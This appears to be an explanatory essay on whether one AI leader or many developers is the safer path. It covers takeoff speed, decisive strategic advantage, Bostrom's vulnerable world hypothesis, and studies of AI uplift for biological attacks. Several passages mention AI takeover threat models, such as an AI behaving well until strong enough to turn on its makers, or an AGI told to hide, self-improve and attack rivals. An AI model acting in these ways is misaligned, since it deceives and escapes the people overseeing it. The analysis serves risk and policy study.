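# One AI leader or many: weighing the risk of proliferation against the risk of concentrated power

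## What is being traded, and why takeoff speed brings it up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff", and they have argued for years about how long it will last.

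Takeoff speed affects how many companies and governments will hold very capable systems at the same time. A slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up with the leader, so many groups may end up with dangerous abilities, including some that are careless or hostile. A fast takeoff may leave one developer so far ahead that nobody can match it or stop it. Anyone with influence over AI policy therefore has to weigh the risk that dangerous capabilities spread too widely against the risk that too few people end up with too much power.

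### The basic terms

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A takeoff would be fast if a laboratory had an AI about as good as its engineers in January and one that outclassed every human scientist by April, and slow if the same change took fifteen years.

"Roughly human-level" is hard to pin down, so some forecasters use endpoints that are easier to measure. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, the forecast gives about a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than three months, 25% for under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. It came with a warning that the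 numbers were not robust. Even if they are right, both fast and slow takeoff remain serious possibilities.

The usual mechanism for a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as a loop. Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems, and advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. They consider the evidence preliminary but consistent with such a loop, and think the productivity gains from automated research are approaching, but have not reached, the level needed to start one.

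In a single-leader (or unipolar) scenario, one firm, state or coalition is so far ahead in AI that no other actor can match or restrain it. A company might be in that position if its AI systems did ten years' worth of research while its nearest rival did one year's worth. It might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all others and to keep that position.

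In a many-developer (or multipolar) scenario, several independent actors hold AI of comparable strength. A participant in the discussion of *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* imagined a hundred AGIs, most held by governments and a few by companies or rich individuals. Ideally, none would have more than a fifth of the total power, and if one threatened to destroy everything, the other ninety-nine would oppose it. Another participant replied that such a balance would be too unstable to last more than a few years.

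Proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors. Suppose a company trains a model that can design a dangerous virus. A rival might train an equally capable model eight months later. Thieves might copy the first company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so obtain the model itself. Or a third company might release an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run.

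Power concentration means a small group gains large, unchecked power over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves the word "extreme" for cases with three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the holders use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. One of its examples is a head of state who has loyal AI systems carry out orders, and so no longer needs the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could once have refused or staged a coup.

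### The argument for a single leader, and the reply

The case for preferring a fast takeoff on grounds of proliferation has five steps.

1. When AI improves gradually, followers stay close behind the leader, and many firms and states reach any given dangerous capability at about the same time.
2. Among many holders, some will be careless and some will be hostile.
3. For certain capabilities, one careless or hostile holder may be enough to cause a catastrophe, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed as the "vulnerable world hypothesis".
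4. An actor far ahead of everyone else could stop others from reaching the capability, through sabotage, surveillance, or an offer to share the benefits with those who abstain.
5. A fast takeoff is more likely to produce an actor that far ahead, so on this count fast takeoff looks safer than slow.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) considers a fairly slow takeoff in which developers have learned to make AGI follow orders. The first AGI would have no miraculous way to stop rival projects. It would have to hack into them and then watch for new ones, and the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. If nobody attempts it, the number of AGIs grows until some owner tells one to hide, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. Herd compared this with the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far, though with only nine nuclear powers. Herd thought a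 handful of superintelligences under different governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

The argument depends heavily on the third step, which in turn depends on whether attack is easier than defence. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) compares rogue AIs to criminals. A society can keep a fair number of criminals in check as long as most people cooperate and no single criminal can do overwhelming damage. A world of many AIs could keep a few dangerous ones in check in the same way if defence is at least as strong as attack, but if attack is much stronger, even one dangerous AI may be more than it can handle.

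A fast takeoff may leave fewer actors with a dangerous capability, but it may also leave society less prepared for any one of them. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. AI could therefore speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines and still leave the defenders behind.

The main counterargument is that a lead that lets its holder stop everyone else from building dangerous AI also lets it do many other things that nobody can prevent. According to Chan and colleagues, the checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no party can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first, so the danger could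 begin before the leader has gained anything.

Power is far from equally shared today, but it is dispersed enough for rivals to matter. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. A person or group could still gain unchecked power through armies, economies, governments or control of information. One objection in the discussion of *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* is that a good political system may not be enough protection. Centralized power has worked tolerably well in some countries because the state can't do much unless many people cooperate. A superintelligence that carries out one person's orders removes that requirement, so everyone else has to trust that person.

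### Early statements of the two sides

Cotton-Barratt and Ord were early in asking which speed of takeoff would be preferable, when most discussion was about which was more likely. They favoured slow takeoff for three reasons. Safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would grow, which might lead to hundreds of times as much work on the problem as before. There would also be more actors, because commercial developers would probably license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to develop comparable alternatives.

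They were cautious about this last reason. They thought a world of many developers had some advantages, but did not think it was clearly better overall. It would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term, and it would be less exposed to a single failure, such as one AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. They concluded that people should push for slow takeoff where they have any influence, but aim their current safety research at fast takeoff, which would leave little time to do that research later.

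By 2023 slow takeoff had become part of OpenAI's strategy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the safest course was for AGI to come soon and for takeoff from there to be slow. People who argued for slow, continuous takeoff that year conceded that it probably meant more actors and wider proliferation than a sudden jump by one laboratory, but they thought an early start would partly make up for this. If AGI came soon, the leaders would still be a few Western companies, which might coordinate on safety, whereas a later start would bring in more companies and more states. So they too saw a growing number of developers as a drawback, and they hoped to get the extra time that gradual progress brings while the field was still small.

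Critics replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. That limits the practical use of arguments about which speed is better. The objection matters less for the choice between one leader and many, because governments and companies can affect the number of developers through measures such as security against theft, export controls, mergers and decisions about what to publish.

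### Three things "concentration" can mean

Takeoff speed is only a rough guide to the number of actors. For this reason the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a different scale, running from concentrated takeoff, inside one organization in one country, to distributed takeoff, across many organizations and countries. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, agreed that this aspect of takeoff is highly important, but objected that "concentrated" has three meanings:

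- how many organizations build the most advanced AI;
- how many organizations run it and offer it to users, which affects how many people can use it;
- how many people decide what the AI does, and so what aims it serves.

Suppose one company builds the best model in the world and licenses it to two hundred firms, which run it on their own machines for a billion customers. Development is as concentrated as it can be, but provision is spread widely, and so is control, since each customer sets the model's tasks. Now suppose five companies build equally good models, but a national government has placed all five under its president's command. Development is less concentrated than in the first case, but one person has control. Someone who judged the risk of unchecked power by counting developers would wrongly conclude that the first case is more dangerous.

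A commenter on Barnett's essay doubted that the three can be separated, arguing that whoever owns the software and the machines can cut off everyone else. The commenter expected owners to do so during takeoff. Barnett replied with the example of Amazon, which rents out servers but lets customers decide what runs on them. Amazon depends on the revenue, and contracts and law also bind it. The reply is convincing for ordinary times but weaker for an intelligence explosion, when a developer might gain more by using its best systems for its own research than by renting them out. Chan and colleagues observe that companies already use the systems relevant to automated AI research internally first. Wide use today is therefore poor evidence that control would stay widely spread through a takeoff.

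The same distinction applies to proliferation. A company that offers a model through its own website can watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests, even with a hundred million users. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do either for the copies other people run. Because the risks differ, a policy can allow wide use of a model while restricting who has its weights.

### AI takeover as a third risk

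Proliferation and power concentration both involve people with powerful tools. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing aims that nobody intended gain control themselves. Researchers call an AI "aligned" when its aims match those of its makers or of humanity, and "misaligned" when they do not. The distinction between takeover and power concentration matters because a single leader whose AI is misaligned soon loses unchecked power to the AI.

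The number of developers also affects this risk, in both directions. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a safe outcome. If a large population of AGIs survives, about ten percent of them will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. They tentatively conclude that many AGIs are safer than one, though they grant that a long war among AGIs could kill human bystanders. Their example assumes that the AGIs turn out differently from one another. If every developer uses similar methods with the same flaw, all the AGIs may be misaligned, and the advantage of having many largely disappears.

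*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that the makers of a single dominant AI have one attempt at alignment, whereas with many AIs, later developers can learn from earlier developers' mistakes. Researchers found workable methods for today's language models in much this way, by trial and error, when specialists in 2015 would hardly have known where to begin. However, competition may favour AIs that put all their resources into their own expansion over those that put some into helping people, so even a population that starts out aligned could drift out of alignment.

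### The order of the questions

The choice between one AI leader and many depends first on whether any developer could pull decisively ahead. If none could, there will be no single leader, and the task is to live with many developers. If one could, two separate questions follow: how likely catastrophe is when many actors have the technology, and how bad the outcome would be if one actor held unchecked power.

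The value of having a leader then depends on how it behaves. A leader with no close rivals might take more care over safety or might grow careless, and even a careful leader could use its power badly, so safety and the use of power are separate questions. The answers may differ for a company, a national government and a coalition of countries, which raises the question of who the leader should be. The next question is whether the leader's power can be limited without spreading the technology, since any success there would make the trade less harsh. These questions should be answered before comparing analysts' overall verdicts and asking what probabilities would make one leader a better bet than many.

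## Checking whether one developer could pull decisively ahead

A developer needs more than the best model to become the single leader. A decisive strategic advantage has to hold "across all levers of power", as Patell and Guest put it in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). A company could have the best model for five years and still have to obey courts and buy chips from abroad. A state could have much better AI than its rivals and still not dare to attack one with nuclear missiles.

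One developer could pull decisively ahead only if a small lead in AI grew into a large one and the large lead gave that developer power over everyone else, and either step could fail.

### How a small lead could grow

As long as people do most of the research, the leader and its rivals improve their models at similar speeds. That would change if the leader's AI systems took over the research while its rivals still depended on their staff.

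*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect a sharp change at that point. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster, because developers keep adding computing power and finding more efficient methods. Once AI does a large share of research, total research effort will grow much faster too. By the paper's estimate, this will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

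Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If both work at the same speed, the lead is worth seven weeks of progress. Now suppose the leader automates its research and starts working ten times as fast. The rival, still working at the old speed, takes seven weeks to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes 70 weeks' worth of progress.

The research organization Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each model. It reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the score rises about two points in seven weeks, a difference too small to show reliably which of two models is better. In seventy weeks it rises about 19 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026.

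The result depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speed-up. The table shows how much progress the leader would make before its rival reached the same point.

| Head start | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Fifty times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 14 weeks' worth | 70 weeks' worth | nearly 7 years' worth |
| Seven months | 14 months' worth | nearly 6 years' worth | about 29 years' worth |

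The speed-up could be small if research depends on large experiments, because automated researchers would share a limited supply of computing power. It could also shrink as the easier discoveries run out. Automation would probably come gradually, so the gap would open more slowly than in the example, but it would still open if the rival followed the same path seven weeks behind.

Even then, the leader would have little time to use its advantage. Once the rival automates its own research, it also works ten times as fast, so it needs only seven weeks to make the 70 weeks' worth of progress that separates it from the leader. To stop the rival from getting such a system at all, the leader has to act within the first seven weeks.

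Some people expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On this view, once AI does the research, any lead can only grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, thinks a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and substantially superhuman AI. That is plausible if AI greatly speeds up research. However, a rival on the same path would still reach each level a few months after the leader, unless the leader used those months to stop it. If progress eventually slowed, the rival would catch up.

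### Why Kokotajlo withdrew his argument

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff, which he pictured as the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He reasoned that a thirty-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else for much of history, but probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that the necessary lead gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that in a slow AI takeoff it might be between four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and he thought an AI project had a reasonable chance of keeping one for the few years it would need.

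He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage. In claiming that a project could keep its lead, he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has a hundred ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals would need a year to find them. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the rivals need only about five weeks, so the project loses most of its lead in time even if it keeps all its ideas secret.

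Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This is the case where all projects keep all their discoveries secret. If the leader instead makes only 10% of the new discoveries it uses and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks dramatically.

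Leaks would have a similar effect on the seven-week lead. Suppose the leader has a tenfold speed-up, but 90% of its results reach the rival immediately through publications, departing employees or theft. Each week the rival gains nine weeks' worth of progress from the leader's work and one from its own, so it moves as fast as the leader. It reaches the leader's starting point in five days and stays about five days behind from then on, so even a tenfold speed-up would give the leader very little advantage without secrecy.

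Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs. By his estimate, a project would need a lead of about three years if progress were ten times faster, so seven weeks would be far too short. Seven weeks would be enough only if progress were more than 200 times faster. This is a rough check, because his starting figure of thirty years was a guess about technology in general, but it suggests that a typical lead today would be decisive only with an extreme speed-up.

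A reader replied that leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as research does, which would let a project keep more of its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. He also suggested that a project doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. His correction therefore counts mainly against a decisive lead in a takeoff spread across many organizations, and much less if one laboratory does most of the relevant research and keeps the results secret.

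### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note presented as work in progress, argues that in that second case the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

The argument assumes that developers have learned to align AI. Someone then has to decide what the AGI should do, and who has the last word when its instructions are unclear. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would control both the AGI and the more capable systems that the AGI helped to build.

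If an intelligence explosion quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the board would control something far more capable than anything the rest of the world had. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It might also choose to give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but for a time it would determine what happened to everyone else.

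Forethought admits that this is speculative. How likely it is depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the intelligence explosion.

The faster research goes, the more the project gains before anyone can respond. If research only doubled in speed, a project seven weeks ahead would make fourteen weeks' worth of progress in that time, and other governments would have time to see what was happening. At fifty times the old speed, it would make nearly seven years' worth.

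How long an intelligence explosion lasts affects how capable the AI becomes before progress slows. If the explosion ended after one year's worth of progress, the leader would briefly have somewhat better models before its rivals reached the same limit. If it continued through several decades' worth, the leader could have weapons and industries that its rivals did not yet understand.

Forethought uses "concentration" to mean the extent to which the project can do all this without outsiders. If the project needs only the chips and trained models it already has, outsiders have little bargaining power. If it needs more chips, power stations or experiments in other people's laboratories, its suppliers can refuse to help or demand a share of control.

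A decisive lead is most likely if the explosion is very fast, very long and very concentrated. A fast explosion could end too soon to produce such a lead, and one that lasts for years could be spread across so many companies that none gets far ahead. Forethought says current evidence cannot rule out an explosion with all three features, but gives no probability. Even so, the possibility is enough to make the single-leader scenario worth planning for.

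### Nuclear weapons and foreign suppliers

A country that got far ahead in AI would still face rivals that could destroy its cities. Patell and Guest point out that to have a decisive advantage, it would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would take a set of difficult technical achievements. They cite Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani on this point, and report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage.

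The standard is very high because nuclear weapons do so much damage. If a rival can launch 300 warheads and the leader stops 99% of them, three still get through. The leader would have to find the missiles hidden in submarines and on mobile launchers, disable the systems that order a launch, or shoot down almost every warhead in flight. It would also have to be confident of success without having tried any of this in a real war.

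Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even this. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That might be possible with a lead of many years, but it is hard to believe with a lead of seven weeks, because the leader would have to build the factories first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A leader with little time would more likely use cyberattacks on a rival's command systems or AI laboratories, since these attacks require much less construction.

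Nuclear weapons are also a poor defence against some of the ways a leader could gain power. They do not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. Even a nuclear power would find it hard to threaten retaliation against a country that simply outgrew it economically or won over its officials by persuasion. Kokotajlo imagined a similar case, in which a company takes over the US government from within, using advanced technology to help with lobbying and activism, and never has to fight it. Forethought considers a company less likely than a state to become a world government, because the government of the company's home country starts with far more force and can take control of the company.

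Foreign suppliers are another check. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to go to war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply unless the leading country gave them access to its model weights.

An embargo would take time to work, because it would stop deliveries of new chips without affecting those already in data centres. It could be very effective against an intelligence explosion that took years and needed several generations of hardware, but it would hardly matter in one that took seven weeks on existing machines. A coalition that included the chip-making countries would not face a chip embargo, but countries outside it might still attack before the leader became too strong.

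### How far ahead the leaders are now

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the top position between then and June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead among them was o1's, at 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay in the lead by replacing its own top model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, and OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in a row. Globaia, whose chart uses Epoch's data and runs to a later date, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories. Companies therefore often lead for longer than seven weeks, though none has kept the lead permanently.

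The differences in score are often tiny. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on Epoch's index. After Epoch recalculated its scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several models would have led somewhat longer if it had counted only statistically significant changes.

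More recent results also show a close race. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on a separate index published by Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The new model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). That is a clear lead on one test, but it is far smaller than the gap in the tenfold example.

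From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. That was up from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace.

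The true lag of open models may be longer. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving the public scores. Leading companies also do not always release their best models.

The gap between countries is wider than the gap between the top American companies. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. If automated research began in one American company, an American competitor would probably be the first to catch up, and a Chinese developer would follow some months later. The United States therefore has a better chance of a long lead than any one of its companies does.

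### What today's leads imply for an intelligence explosion

These figures are a rough estimate of the head start a leader might have when automated research takes off, but they don't show how much faster its research would then become. Four months is a short lag today, but if the leader's research ran ten times faster for those four months, it would gain more than three years' worth of progress, so a close race now could still lead to a very large gap.

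The figures are better evidence about how quickly discoveries spread. Rivals have repeatedly caught up with the leader, which they could hardly have done if it had kept everything important to itself. Kokotajlo describes this shared benefit as a strong wind behind all the cars. Discoveries might spread more slowly if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer employees would know the results and be able to take them to a competitor. Companies would also have more reason to stop publishing.

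Epoch's index might not show such a change in time, because it covers only models with enough public test results. If a company kept its best system for internal use, its real lead could grow for months while its public models stayed level with everyone else's.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly available model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, InfoCity reports. OpenAI offers the model to businesses and outside developers, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so they can also benefit from some of any speed-up in research. A company that used a model like this internally for several months before releasing it would be closer to the tenfold example. Governments that want early warning of a decisive lead would need to know how long companies hold back their strongest research systems and how much faster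 the companies' own research goes in the meantime.

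## Estimating the danger when many actors hold the technology

If no developer pulls decisively ahead, several companies and governments will have AI of similar strength, and others will follow within months. The danger depends on what the AI lets each of them do. The number of groups that have it matters far more if each could use it to start a pandemic than if it only gives them excellent translation software.

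### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot return a ball to the urn after drawing it.

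Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments would have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, and some people would still have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

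Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

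He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors can devastate civilization and have strong reasons to do so. In his example, either Cold War superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear forces by attacking first, so each would have been afraid to wait.
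- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation. He imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden risk, and responsible people cause the disaster by accident. A physics experiment might unexpectedly convert the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

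Limiting the number of actors would reduce some of these dangers much more than others. Every new holder adds to the danger from "easy nukes", but a first strike needs only two frightened states, and an accident needs only one laboratory.

Even a weapon that is harder to make can create a Type 1 vulnerability if it does enough damage. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, in which case most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions after one release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

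He argues that two capacities together would stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities. The first is extremely effective preventive policing, which would let states stop anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world GDP. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even against their immediate interests. In theory, one superpower could provide this by imposing a solution on everyone else.

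That last possibility connects to the case for a single AI leader, but Bostrom does not claim that such a leader would be good overall. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despot and that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has shown that small groups are becoming deadlier. He says he has seen no data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the most powerful weapons had become far more lethal but that the heavier ones needed large support teams. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

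This is reassuring about AI only if the worst weapons continue to require large teams. AI that could do the work of many specialists might remove that requirement, which would make past figures a poor guide. Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme but unlikely cases, since too much government could produce extreme disasters as well. His objection is a good reason to look for direct evidence of what AI adds to a small group's abilities.

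### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose n actors hold a dangerous technology, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their risks are independent, the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1%, five actors produce a yearly risk of about 0.5%, and 500 produce a risk of about 39%.

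| Number of actors | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

While the total risk is small, it is close to n times p, so having ten times as many actors is about as bad as a tenfold rise in the risk from each. The risk also builds up over time. If p is 0.1% a year, five actors have about a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, and 500 would almost certainly cause one.

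The same arithmetic applies to well-meaning people who make mistakes. Suppose twenty laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 64%. Bostrom and others call this the "unilateralist's curse".

The number of actors can be much larger than the number of developers. If five companies keep their model weights secure and block dangerous requests, n might be close to five. If one of them publishes its weights, n includes everyone who can run the model. Nearly all of these people are harmless, but there may be many of them. If a million users each had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk for that year would be nearly 10%.

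Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than eight thousand. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that such attacks are nonetheless very rare because few people want to commit them, and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply the missing expertise, and that sooner or later one of these people will use it to kill millions.

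### Unequal actors and linked risks

In reality, some actors are more dangerous than others. If 499 careful actors each have a yearly risk of 0.001% and one reckless group has a risk of 10%, the combined yearly risk is about 10.4%. Keeping the technology from 250 of the careful actors would lower it to 10.2%, while keeping it from the reckless group would lower it to 0.5%. Where someone can tell careful actors from reckless ones, controlling who has access is therefore more useful than minimizing the number of holders. Controlling access becomes very hard once the weights are public.

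Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose it could take anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the number of remaining would-be destroyers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then help only if the number needed lay between those two figures, which has about an 8% chance of being true.

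The number of would-be destroyers may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian repression radicalizes a significant share of them. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, harsh surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. But his main example is fictional, so it cannot show how large the effect is.

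The result also changes if the actors' risks are linked. Suppose there is an even chance that p is 0.2% for every actor and an even chance that it is zero because the feared weapon doesn't work. The average p is still 0.1%, but the yearly risk from 500 actors falls from 39% to about 32%. If all 500 ran the same model and the only danger was one flaw in it, adding more copies might hardly raise the chance of a catastrophe, though every copy could fail at once.

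Other links between holders make each additional holder more dangerous. If states fear a first strike from one another, the danger could grow faster than the number of states, because five states form ten pairs of potential enemies and ten states form forty-five. Competition might also make developers less careful.

Defence lowers p, the risk from each actor. To make 500 actors as safe as five, it would have to cut p a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%. That would be hard, but it may be possible if an attacker has to get past several independent obstacles.

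### What AI adds to biological danger

Nobody can measure p for an AI-assisted biological attack, because no large one has happened. Researchers instead test whether AI can correctly answer questions about the relevant biology, whether it helps beginners with work on a computer, and whether it helps them in a laboratory.

AI models do very well on the knowledge tests. The Virology Capabilities Test contains 322 difficult questions about why an experiment went wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents also match or exceed experts on longer tasks that require biology and software skills.

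*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this ability beginners could use. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming tasks, usually one each.

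Laboratory work produced a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the process of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

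The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. People with AI tended to get further through the individual procedures, however. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a slight disadvantage as well as a large benefit.

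The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

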